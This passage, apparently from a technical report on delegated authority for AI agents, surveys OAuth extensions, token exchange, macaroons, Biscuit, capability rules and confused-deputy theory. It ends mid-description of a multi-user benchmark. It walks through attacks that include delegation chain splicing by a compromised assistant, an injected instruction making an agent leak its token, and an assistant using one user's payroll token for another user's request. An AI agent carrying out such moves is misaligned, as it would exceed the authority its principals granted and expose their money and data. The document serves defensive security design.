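Their extension to OAuth lets the client send a structured description of what it wants to do. To pay the supplier's invoice, the assistant could specify one payment of 4,800 and give the supplier's name and account number. The authorisation server shows Alice these details and asks her to approve them. It then attaches them to the token or supplies them when the payment service requests them. The payment service can then refuse a payment of 4,900, or a payment of 4,800 to another account. But if a fraudulent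 email gave the assistant a false account number before the assistant made its request, only Alice could catch the error, by checking the details on the approval screen.

Carelessly written structured requests can also grant too much, because the values in one description combine in every possible way. Suppose the assistant needs to read payroll and create tickets. If it lists the actions "read" and "create" with the data types "payroll" and "tickets" in one description, the request covers all four combinations, including creating payroll records. Lodderstedt and colleagues' solution is to send a separate description for each intended pair.

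The extension has no general way to tell whether one request asks for more than another, because each service defines its own terms. For example, "write" includes "read" at some services but not at others. The extension also gives clients no standard way to look up what a service's descriptions should contain. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one to replace the separate agreements that clients now rely on. An agent that discovers new services while it works would benefit more from this than a conventional program, whose developer can read the documentation beforehand.

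### Ten payments of 4,900

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. If the limit is 5,000 per payment, the assistant can pay ten invoices of 4,900 and spend 49,000 of the company's money. Someone can also split a bill of 9,800 into two payments that each pass. The signed list doesn't change as payments are made, so checking it again doesn't show what the assistant has already paid.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, defines permission as a rule that takes the agent, the proposed transaction and the current state of the system, and returns "allow" or "deny". A fixed list uses only the agent and the transaction, so it cannot enforce a spending limit that also depends on the amount already spent.

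The payment service can keep that amount in a counter. Let *T* be the total so far this month and *B* the monthly budget. The service accepts a payment *x* only if

*x* ≤ 5,000 and *T* + *x* ≤ *B*,

and then adds *x* to *T*. With a budget of 20,000, four payments of 4,900 bring the total to 19,600. A fifth would bring it to 24,500, so the service refuses.

The service has to check and update the counter in a single step. Otherwise it could check two simultaneous requests against the same total of 14,700, approve both, and let spending reach 24,500. Zhou and Zhang note a similar condition on Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's history and budgets to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. They also warn that an agent may retry an operation when it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded, so the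 payment service should record invoice numbers as well as amounts.

A counter covers only the payments that pass through it. If the company used three payment services, each with its own counter and a budget of 20,000, the assistant could spend 60,000. A shared counter would fix this, but every service would have to check it online, so the company could no longer approve payments offline. The company must also decide whose spending to count. With the merged list, the service can keep a total for the assistant but not for Alice.

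Lodderstedt and colleagues define common fields for locations, actions, types of data, particular resources and levels of privilege, but not for a running total. A payment service could define its own field for a monthly budget of 20,000 and have the authorisation server sign it. The signature would protect that figure from tampering, but the service would still have to keep track of how much had been spent.

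### Where a fixed list is enough

A fixed list works well for an agent that serves one principal, does one narrow task and relies on permissions that seldom change. Suppose Bob runs a separate agent that reads the code repository every night and writes him a summary of the changes. Its list has one line, "code repository: read", and is replaced each evening, so an outdated permission lasts at most one night. Reading the repository doesn't use up an allowance, so the service doesn't need to count reads. The repository can also check the list while the company's authorisation server is down.

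This arrangement works only while Bob is the only user. If Alice starts asking the same agent for summaries, it will read the repository for her under the same valid list, although she has no permission to read it herself.

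## Delegation tokens and delegation chains

A delegation token identifies both the agent making a request and the person whose authority the agent is using. When one agent passes work to another, the token can also record each agent in turn. If the shared assistant reads payroll, for example, a delegation token can show whether it is doing so for Alice or for Bob, while a permission list can show only that the assistant may read payroll.

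### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, IETF standard RFC 8693) distinguishes two ways for the assistant to act with Alice's authority.

Under impersonation, the assistant gets a token that names only Alice. As with a shared password, the payment service can't tell the assistant from Alice, but the company can limit the token, for example by making it expire after a minute or work only once.

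Under delegation, the token names Alice as the person represented and the assistant as the party acting. The payment service can log both names and block the assistant without blocking Alice. It can also apply a stricter rule to the assistant, such as a limit of 1,000 instead of 5,000.

Both kinds of token separate Alice's requests from Bob's, because a token for Bob's work names Bob and the payment service would refuse it. They don't help if the assistant uses Alice's token for something Bob asked it to do.

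### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and the assistant hands the job to a second agent that specialises in payments. The assistant already holds a token that names Alice and itself. The payment agent needs a token of its own, which it can get by an exchange:

1. The assistant sends the payment agent the task and the token.
2. The payment agent sends the authorisation server that token (the subject token) and its own credential (the actor token). It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
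3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy.
4. If the policy allows the exchange, the server issues a new token for the payment service.
5. The payment agent presents the new token with its request.

The new token is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed tokens made up of named fields. Without its dates and signature, it might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
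  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "pay-invoice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "shared-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the company's authorisation server, and the audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token. The top-level subject (`sub`) is Alice. The outer `act` field identifies the payment agent as the current actor, and the `act` field inside it identifies the assistant as the previous one. In a longer chain, the fields would nest further, with the earliest actor innermost.

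Jones and colleagues specify that a service using this record may consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the shared assistant's earlier role shouldn't affect whether the payment service approves this payment.

A separate field, `may_act`, controls who can join the chain. It belongs in the token that goes into the exchange:

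```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "may_act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
}
```

If Bob's ticket agent tried to exchange this token, the server could refuse because the token doesn't list that agent. But the field that lists agents is optional, and the standard doesn't require the server to enforce it.

The standard leaves other choices to each company. The actor token is optional, and an exchange without one can only produce impersonation. A company may let callers exchange tokens without authenticating themselves, so a thief could trade one stolen token for others. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Alice withdraws the assistant's token, the payment agent's token keeps working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel both.

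If the payment agent names two scopes and two services in one request, it is asking for both scopes at both services, even if it needs only one at each. The structured requests of Lodderstedt and colleagues can produce similar unintended combinations.

### A delegation that the user signs

In a token exchange the authorisation server signs the result, and nothing in the token proves that Alice herself agreed to it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user sign the delegation. Their framework has three credentials:

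- The user's ID token describes Alice. Her login provider issues and signs it, as in an ordinary OpenID Connect login.
- The agent-ID token describes the assistant. It contains at least an identifier and may list the agent's capabilities, limitations and links to other systems.
- The delegation token authorises the assistant to act for Alice. She signs it, and it sets out the scope and the conditions under which it remains valid.

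The delegation token also refers to the other two, for example by containing their hashes. This ties it to one user and one agent, so the check fails if anyone attaches Alice's approval to a different agent. A service that trusts the login provider can verify all three.

South and colleagues illustrate the value of the agent-ID token with a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal under the doctor's basic credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, including a specialist's video assessment that it can't process. The agent diagnoses from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated that the agent could only read text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

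A signed delegation may also matter in law. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an act it never authorised if a third party reasonably believed it had. South and colleagues argue that a verifiable delegation would let third parties rely less on appearances, though they acknowledge that courts have not yet settled how agency law applies to autonomous software.

Under this scheme, the login provider could track an agent's activity across services. W3C verifiable credentials would reduce its ability to do so, but South and colleagues note that OpenID Connect has better-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens.

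### From plain language to rules

Most people won't write a formal permission list, and an agent can take instructions in ordinary sentences. South and colleagues advise against relying on those sentences for security. A phrase such as "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning, and an injected instruction could persuade the model to read it differently. They would use a model only to draft the rules:

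1. The user writes what the agent may do, such as read and write the directories for "projectAlpha" but stay out of the financial folders.
2. A model translates this into a formal policy that names each permitted and forbidden folder.
3. The user corrects the policy if necessary and approves it.
4. Ordinary software enforces the approved policy.

The rules mainly restrict resources, such as folders and databases, because software can list these exactly. A task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to define as a set of permitted operations. Restricting resources limits tasks indirectly, since an agent that can't open the payroll database can't report on salaries.

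The same method could work between agents. In another example from the paper, a project-management agent forwards a request for financial data to an accounting agent, along with a description of what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with a structured interpretation of that description, such as read-only access to two columns of a transactions dataset. The user or the first agent approves this before the accounting agent sends any data.

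The weak point is the user's review. A long policy is hard to compare with the sentence it came from, and people who receive frequent approval requests tend to accept them unread. Policies also go out of date. In the "projectAlpha" example, the model's policy denies access to a folder called "financials2023", but that rule wouldn't cover a 2027 folder created later. A policy that denies everything it doesn't mention would be safer here. South and colleagues offer a reasonable design but no measured error rate, because they leave the reliability of the translation for future work.

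### Macaroons: restrictions that a holder can add

In a token exchange, only the authorisation server can narrow a permission, so an agent must contact the server each time it delegates. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the token's holder narrow the permission, which security engineers call attenuation.

The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly compute it without the key or recover the key from the code.

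Suppose the payment service has a secret key *K* and issues the assistant a macaroon with the identifier "Alice-17". The first signature is

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "Alice-17").

The service then adds a restriction, using the first signature as the key:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "amount at most 5,000").

It gives the assistant the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀ or *K*. Before passing the macaroon to the payment agent, the assistant adds a restriction of its own:

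*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "recipient is the supplier").

The payment agent gets the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂. When the agent requests a payment, the payment service starts from *K* and recomputes each signature in order. If the result equals *s*₂, the service checks that the payment satisfies both restrictions.

The assistant could add its restriction because it had *s*₁, the only key that step needs. The payment agent can use *s*₂ in the same way to add another. To remove the assistant's restriction, it would have to present the macaroon with *s*₁ as its signature. It can't work back from *s*₂ to *s*₁, and it can't compute *s*₁ from the beginning without *s*₀ or *K*. If it deletes the text of the restriction but keeps *s*₂, the service computes *s*₁, which doesn't match *s*₂, and refuses the request. Changing 5,000 to 50,000 fails for a similar reason, because every later signature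 would be different.

Adding "amount at most 50,000" at the end would produce a valid macaroon, but the limit of 5,000 would still apply because the service requires a payment to satisfy every restriction.

The protection depends on the assistant keeping *s*₁ secret. If the assistant discloses its own macaroon, perhaps because of an injected instruction, the payment agent can use that one and avoid the added restriction. A basic macaroon limits what the payment agent can do, but it doesn't identify the agents in the chain, because it is a bearer token and doesn't record who added each restriction.

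### Biscuit's public-key version

A service needs *K* to check a macaroon, but anyone with *K* can also create a new macaroon with no restrictions. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*, a proposal for an Agent Identity Protocol, that this makes every verifier a potential forger. The risk is small when the payment service checks only macaroons it issued, but much larger when several companies need to check the same token, since they would all have to share *K*.

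Biscuit, an open token format, replaces the shared secret with key pairs. The issuer signs the first block of permissions with its private key. That block also contains a new public key, and the issuer gives the matching private key to the assistant. To add a restriction, the assistant creates a second block containing the restriction and another new public key, signs it with the private key it received, and gives the payment agent only the newest private key. The payment agent can add a third block, but it can't remove the second, because it never received the private key needed to sign a different block after the first.

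| | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| What a service needs to check it | The secret key *K* | The issuer's public key |
| Who can create one with no restrictions | The issuer and every service that checks it | Only the issuer |
| How a holder adds a restriction | Computes an HMAC with the current signature as the key | Signs a new block with the newest private key |
| How it expresses restrictions | Conditions that the service understands | Rules in Datalog, a logic language |

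Biscuit defines the token but not how agents identify themselves or send the token over MCP and other protocols. Prakash's protocol adds both. Prakash also notes that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed macaroon-based delegation tokens for agents but have not released an implementation.

### AgentCap's rule for a child token

A system that lets agents delegate needs an exact test for whether a new permission is narrower than the old one. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives one of the simplest. In this system, a policy engine outside the model issues a short-lived capability for a proposed tool call, and a gateway checks it before the call goes ahead. An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent by signing a child token.

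Let the parent token permit action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and a remaining delegation depth *d*. The child's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy all of these conditions:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

Suppose the assistant's token allows three calls to pay the supplier before 14:10, with a depth of 2. The assistant can give the payment agent a token for one call before 14:05, with a depth of 1. The payment agent can pass that call to another agent with a depth of 0, and that agent cannot delegate it further. Each token is at least as narrow as its parent, so none can allow more than the first. Depth must decrease with each delegation, so every chain ends.

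The gateway checks a chain from the newest token back to the first. At each step it verifies the token's signature, compares the token with a record of its parent's limits, and checks whether it has been withdrawn. Withdrawing the assistant's token therefore disables every token derived from it, which an ordinary OAuth token exchange does not guarantee.

The equality signs make this rule stricter than Biscuit's. If the assistant has a capability for all supplier payments, it can't derive a child capability for just one supplier, because the resource would be different. The policy engine would have to issue a separate capability. But the gateway never has to work out whether one resource description falls inside another, the problem that left Rich Authorization Requests without a general method of comparison.

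The rule compares each child with its parent but not with its siblings. An assistant with a budget of three calls could create two children with three calls each, and both would pass. To keep the total at three, the gateway must also count the calls of both children against the parent's budget.

### What the Agent Identity Protocol's tests measured

Checking a chain takes time, and each step makes the token longer. Prakash measured both in March 2026, with versions of the protocol in Rust and Python. The simple form of the token is a signed JWT and covers one step. The longer form uses Biscuit, and each delegating agent adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason.

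| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to verify a one-step token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Size of a one-step token | 356 bytes |
| Added size per delegation step | 340 to 380 bytes |
| Time to verify a chain with five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Added time for one MCP tool call | About 0.2 ms |
| Added time for a task with two agents | 2.35 ms of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |

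The last result comes from ten runs in which one agent delegated to another and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model took up nearly all of the time. The percentage would be higher with a faster model, but a 2-millisecond delay would rarely matter to an agent. Prakash ran everything on one computer, so the figures exclude any time an agent would spend fetching another organisation's keys over the internet. They do show that the cryptography is fast enough to use on every call.

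Prakash also ran 600 adversarial tests, which consisted of six attacks repeated 100 times each:

| Attack | Agent Identity Protocol | Plain signed JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the delegated scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate more times than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Present an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
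| Delegate without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Alter the token | Rejected | Rejected |

The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, plain JWTs stopped 400, and a system without signatures stopped none. Because the checks follow fixed rules, repeating an attack 100 times adds little information. The two attacks that only the new protocol stopped also break rules that plain JWTs don't have. The comparison shows that the implementation enforces its own rules, but not how the protocol would fare against a skilled attacker free to choose a method.

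All six attacks involved an invalid token or an invalid delegation attempt. The tests don't cover an assistant with valid authority being tricked into paying a fraudulent invoice. Requiring a reason wouldn't prevent this, since "pay supplier invoice" satisfies the rule that the reason can't be empty. Prakash says the token can't prevent misuse within the granted scope.

The protocol also has narrower limits. A thief can reuse a captured token until it expires, unless the connection prevents this. An agent can append a signed report of its result and costs, but the signature only identifies who signed the report, and the agent may have invented the contents. A budget in a token sets a ceiling for that token but doesn't track total spending, so the company still needs a counter to stop ten payments of 4,900.

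### Chains that describe a delegation that never happened

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chiradeep Chhaya, February 2026) argues that the `act` fields can be misleading even when every signature is valid. An auditor could find the assistant and the payment agent in those fields and wrongly conclude that Alice's authority passed from one to the other as recorded.

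Chhaya's attack doesn't involve editing a token, which would break its signature. It gets an honest authorisation server to sign a false one. Suppose an attacker has taken control of the shared assistant, which holds a token for Alice, and that a ticket agent works only for Bob. The attack would go like this:

1. The assistant obtains a credential that identifies the ticket agent. It might find one in a shared log, or the ticket agent might be malicious too and hand one over.
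2. The assistant sends the authorisation server Alice's token as the subject token and the ticket agent's credential as the actor token.
3. The server finds that both are genuine. RFC 8693 does not require it to check that they belong to the same piece of work.
4. The server signs a new token in which the ticket agent is acting for Alice, with the assistant as the previous actor.

Alice never agreed to this, and if the credential was stolen, the ticket agent had no part in it either. The assistant benefits if a service trusts the ticket agent more than it trusts the assistant. In one of Chhaya's examples, an agent that can roll back production software may act only for the engineer on call, after extra approvals. A spliced token bypasses those approvals by making the delegation to that agent appear to come from a routine software release.

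Chhaya lists five conditions that must all hold:

1. The system uses nested `act` fields to record more than one delegation.
2. An attacker controls an agent that takes part in several chains.
3. That agent can present a subject token from one chain with an actor credential from another.
4. The authorisation server doesn't check that the two belong together.
5. Somebody uses the recorded history for more than information, for example in an audit or a decision about trust.

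A shared assistant makes the second condition easier to meet because it takes part in both Alice's and Bob's chains by design. Chhaya derived the attack from the text of the standard, with help from two AI models, and did not demonstrate it on a working system. The write-up cites a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID login system, in which a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from. That vulnerability also involved a failure to check where a token belongs, but it did not involve splicing.

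### Is the history only informational?

The standard forbids services to base access decisions on earlier actors, so its defenders can argue that it already deals with the problem and that a company that breaks this rule is at fault. Chhaya replies that companies will rely on the record of earlier actors whatever the standard says. Auditors use logs to decide who was responsible, and in fields such as health care the law may require those logs to be accurate. Companies also use the chain to check whether a person approved an action or how many agents handled it, and the results can determine whether the action goes ahead.

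Chhaya's reply is convincing for audits, but the objection has a more basic weakness. The ticket agent is the spliced token's current actor, which the standard expects services to consider, so a service could follow the rule about earlier actors exactly and still grant access that nobody intended. Chhaya's fifth condition is too narrow because a false current actor can do harm even if everyone ignores the history.

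OAuth always depends on a trustworthy authorisation server, but this attack works even when the server is trustworthy and follows the standard, because the server has no rule for comparing the two tokens it receives.

### Repairing the exchange

The most direct fix is to make the server check who may act next. If Alice's token has a `may_act` field that lists only the payment agent, a server that enforces the field will reject the ticket agent's credential. But it may not be clear which agents an assistant needs until it is halfway through a task, and a list of every agent it might use would be long and permissive.

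An audience check avoids the long list. The subject token's audience is the intended next actor, and the server requires the actor token to identify the same party. The server then rejects any exchange that pairs a token addressed to the payment agent with the ticket agent's credential. But a compromised assistant could first ask the server for a token addressed to the ticket agent, so the server must also decide whether Alice or the company allows that delegation, using `may_act` or some other policy. The two checks work best together, but they require a call to the server for every delegation.

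Chhaya also suggests adding an audience to each nested `act` field so that later services could check the chain for gaps. This would require changing the standard, which currently excludes such fields from `act`.

The other main repair is for each server that performs an exchange to sign a receipt stating which agent delegated to which, when and with what scope. A later service or auditor could then check every receipt without trusting the last server's account of the whole history. Receipts make tokens longer, and a receipt for a spliced exchange will still be misleading if the server signs it without comparing the tokens first.

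### Drafts for chains of agents

Several people have proposed signed delegation steps to the IETF. The proposals below are all individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a list of delegation records alongside `act`. Each record names the agent that delegates and the agent that receives the authority. It may also include the scope at that step, which can't be wider than the scope at the previous step. The authorisation server must sign every record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign too, so that a dishonest server can't invent a delegation and the agent can't later deny one. These signatures wouldn't expose a compromised assistant that signs a harmful delegation, so the draft also lets the server stop and ask the user, for example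 when an agent is new or the action is risky. The current version of the draft expires on 8 December 2026.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six types of chain by combining two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. The evidence is either the authorisation server's statement alone or that statement plus a proof that each agent signs as it acts. A token can disclose the whole chain, a part that the server selects, or only the current actor. If each agent must sign for its own step, an attacker with a stolen token for the ticket agent also needs that agent's private key to carry out a splice. Disclosing less protects privacy, but a service that sees only the current actor can't enforce a rule about the path. This version of the document expires on 17 December.

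*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors in several kinds of OAuth token. The draft dates from April and had an expiry date of 1 November. A companion draft from July, *OAuth Actor Proofs*, links the actors' proofs in a hash chain and expires on 5 January 2027. None of the four drafts is a standard, so the format a company adopts now might change or disappear.

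### Delegation across organisations

Work on delegation between organisations is further along. If the assistant needs to check an order in the supplier's system, the supplier has its own authorisation server and no account for Alice. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to carry her identity across:

1. The assistant finds the address of the supplier's authorisation server.
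2. It exchanges its token at the company's own server for a signed grant addressed to the supplier's server.
3. It presents the grant to the supplier's server, which checks the company's signature and issues an access token.
4. It uses this token to query the supplier's order system.

The two organisations must already trust each other's keys. Either server may change the information in the grant. The supplier may know Alice by another name, and the company may leave out details the supplier doesn't need. The draft does not define a format for this information, so the organisations have to agree on what each field means. Liu and colleagues offer their list of records as one possible format.

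The identity chaining draft describes an exchange between two organisations, though the word "chaining" can suggest a path through many. Liubing judged the draft not ready for this reason in the May 2026 review *draft-ietf-oauth-identity-chaining-11 ietf last call Opsdir review*. According to the reply, a longer chain repeats the same exchange, and each server deals only with the grant from the organisation immediately before it. This explanation was added to the abstract, and the reviewer was satisfied.

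Suppose the supplier's system passes the query to a delivery firm. The delivery firm's server checks the supplier's signature but may not check the company's. The grant may include information about Alice and the assistant, but unless it also includes separately signed records, the delivery firm has to trust the supplier that this information is accurate.

The IETF has approved this draft for publication as a proposed standard. In October 2026, version 17 was waiting for an editor, according to the draft's status page (Schwenkschuster and colleagues). So companies will probably have a standard way to carry a user's identity between organisations before they have one for proving each agent's part in the chain. The proposals for proving each part also start with the simplest case. Liu and colleagues cover chains that run in a single line and leave chains that meet at one agent for later.

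## Agents that hold authority from several principals

A delegation token can name Alice as the person the assistant represents, but the assistant can still present it while working for Bob. The payroll service would check the signature, the scope and the holder's key, find them valid, and answer the request. The same kind of failure destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, in the late 1970s.

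### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, tells the story with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turned customers' source code into runnable programs, in a system directory called SYSX. The same directory held a statistics file, STAT, and the billing file, BILL. The compiler had to record its usage in STAT, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The failure then took four steps:

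1. A user ran the compiler, which let users name a file to receive debugging output, and gave the name of the billing file.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse all of SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A rule protecting only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when written and became unsafe only when the company later widened the compiler's permissions.

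In Hardy's analysis, the underlying fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It needed the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a command for "switching hats" that let a program choose between the two. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the command didn't extend easily to authority over things other than files. The shared assistant already has at least three sources of authority, since it acts for Alice, Bob and the company that runs it.

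### Four conditions

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. A privilege (*o*, *r*) is the right to perform operation *o* on resource *r*, and Priv(*p*) is the set of privileges that principal *p* holds. A confused deputy occurs when, for a user *U* and a deputy *D*:

1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*), so the user lacks the privilege.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*), so the deputy has it.
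3. *U* sends a request to *D*.
4. As a consequence of that request, *D* performs *o* on *r*.

All four conditions hold if Bob asks what a colleague earns and the assistant looks it up in payroll. None of them requires bad intentions or a forged, stolen or expired credential. A service can look up the facts behind the first two. The fourth concerns what caused the action, which a valid token doesn't reveal.

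Read literally, the definition also covers the compiler's normal work, because a user who may not write to STAT causes the compiler to write there on every run. Gallo allows for this by letting Priv(*U*) include operations that the user may cause without performing them directly. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, instead have the programmer mark such steps as "endorsed". Either way, someone must decide in advance which uses of the deputy's authority are legitimate services to the user. That decision is much easier to make for a compiler that writes one statistics file than for an assistant that will attempt almost any request.

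### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it gives only the file's name, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the permissions of the account the program runs under. The paper compares this to a door that has no key and opens for the right people.

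When Alice's and Bob's permissions are merged into one list, the assistant requests access to payroll without specifying whose permission it is relying on.

A program that can't choose which authority to use can't reserve one for a particular purpose. But being able to choose doesn't solve the problem by itself, as Miller and colleagues point out, because someone with a ring of labelled keys can still try each one until the door opens. An agent that is refused and retries with the next token in its store does the same.

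### The capability argument

The case for capabilities as a cure for confused deputies rests on their double role, as name and permission:

1. A request to act on a resource must identify the resource.
2. In a capability system, the only way to identify a resource is to pass a capability for it.
3. Users can pass only the capabilities that they hold.
4. Every resource that a user names therefore arrives with the user's own authority over it.
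5. The deputy acts with the capability that came with the request, so it never has to choose between authorities.

In Hardy's version, the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler keeps a separate capability for STAT. A user who has no capability for BILL can't name it, so nobody has to write rules about file names. Hardy and colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill up the computer's storage, but their capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because one mechanism replaced many.

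The argument depends heavily on the second premise. An access list can't satisfy it, since anyone can learn and repeat a file name without having permission to use the file. SPKI certificates don't fully satisfy it either. Miller and colleagues note that the certificate contains the resource's name as readable text, which anyone may copy, and that SPKI has no standard way to attach a certificate to a particular request, so the recipient can't be sure what the sender meant the certificate for. Macaroons narrow a permission but have a similar problem, because a valid one works for any request that meets its restrictions.

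### Bob asks for a report

Suppose Bob asks the assistant to "write a report on what the search project cost this quarter". The assistant's token store contains Bob's token for the code repository and Alice's token for payroll. Both tokens are genuine, current and tied to the assistant's key.

The model uses Bob's token to find out who worked on the project. It then requests those people's salaries using Alice's token, because payroll will accept it. Bob receives an accurate report that includes his colleagues' pay.

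The capability argument fails here at its second premise. Bob never mentioned payroll, and his request, written in ordinary English, carried no authority. The model inferred which resource the task needed and then selected a token that fitted. Sender-constrained tokens make no difference, because the assistant is the rightful holder of both tokens and, as Gallo notes, the constraint restricts who may present a token, not which request it serves.

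The company could make the argument hold again by having its application attach only Bob's tokens to Bob's request. Ordinary code would then choose which tokens to use before the model reads anything.

Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities still leave some attacks open, using a small programming language in which an attacker's code and privileged code share memory. They count a program as safe if, for every protected location, either the attacker can't affect the final value or the attacker could have written that value directly. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker chooses the location, as the Tymshare user did, but not those in which the privileged program already holds the capability and the attacker influences only what it writes. In one example, the program writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a value that the attacker controls.

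The assistant could have the same problem while doing Alice's work. If she asks it to pay an invoice and it takes the account number from a ticket that Bob can edit, Bob decides where the money goes, even though the token and the request are both Alice's.

Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities prevent every such attack only under severe restrictions, which in effect stop privileged code from ever holding a sensitive capability that the attacker lacks. Full provenance tracking prevents these attacks in their whole language. It labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, directly or through a branch in the program, and blocks writes of low-trust values to protected locations. It also blocks some harmless programs. With a language model, it would block even more harmless actions, because any part of the context might have influenced a tool call, so a strict system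 would have to give every call the lowest label in the context. The proofs cover only writes, so they don't address Bob seeing the salaries.

### Proof of continuity

Gallo proposes that authorisation should depend on which request led to an action, as well as on what the agent holds. Each request starts its own chain of steps. The starting set of privileges, *C*₀, is a selection from those of the person who made the request, and each later step *i* carries a set *C*ᵢ. A step is valid only if it meets two conditions:

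- **Proof of relationship:** there is evidence that the step continues the one immediately before it, in the same chain.
- **No expansion:** *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ, so the step carries no privilege that the previous one lacked.

If every step is valid, then *C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀, so no step can use a privilege outside *C*₀. Bob's report begins with *C*₀ = {(read, repository)}. The request to payroll needs (read, payroll), which isn't in that set, so the service refuses it whatever tokens the assistant has. The assistant may carry both Alice's chain and Bob's, but it can't merge them.

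Biscuit and AgentCap also prevent authority from growing, but they compare a token with its parent. A payroll token properly derived from Alice's would pass their checks even if the assistant used it for Bob. Under proof of continuity, the same token could succeed in a chain that Alice started but fail in one that Bob started. The scheme also doesn't require the next agent to be known in advance, which suits agents that create sub-agents as they work.

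The theorem is easy to prove because the rules already contain most of the conclusion. The difficult part is constructing the proof of relationship. Gallo leaves this to a companion design and assumes that nobody can forge the evidence. The model also assumes that the checker, its root keys and the initial grant are sound. When two services describe permissions differently, a translation policy must convert between them, and a careless policy could turn "read project data" into "read payroll" and let Bob see the salaries. Gallo classes that as an error in the policy.

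Language models can make it unclear whose request led to an action. If one context contains messages from both Alice and Bob, the model's payroll request might result from either message or from both. Asking the model which person's request it is serving would leave that choice to the model, which the scheme was meant to prevent. The application has to track this instead, which is simple only if each context contains one person's request.

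*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026), published two months after the first paper, adds a limit on which software may continue a chain. It sorts programs into classes by characteristics relevant to authorisation, such as department or approved build. A rule, *ρ*, sets which classes may follow which, and each step may keep the rule or tighten it, written *ρ*ᵢ₊₁ ⇒ *ρ*ᵢ. If Alice's request permits any finance program to continue it, the next step could narrow this to one approved payment agent but couldn't admit an engineering agent. Authority likewise can't expand as the chain grows.

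The later paper also states the theorem's limits more explicitly. The theorem guarantees that a valid chain never imports outside authority, but not that every action belongs to a chain. That would require every action to pass through a checker (complete mediation) and to be correctly attributed to its cause. If the assistant also holds an old payroll key that works without a chain, Bob's request can still lead to a disclosure. If an injected instruction prompts a payment while the assistant is working for Alice, these checks would allow it because the payment would stay within her chain. An open-source implementation covers only a restricted part of the theory.

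### Can the model keep its users apart?

A company could do without cryptographic credentials and signed permission lists if the model reliably kept track of who had asked for what, but the usual chat format does little to help. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the format has one role for "the user", so an application that serves several people has to put their names into the text. The model then receives "Bob" as a word in a message, not as an authenticated identity.

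Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Muses-Bench and ran 26 models on three scenarios:

- **Conflicting instructions:** between two and ten users with authority levels from 1 to 10 give instructions, and the model must decide which to follow and then carry them out. A chief executive might halt a project that an engineer wants to continue.
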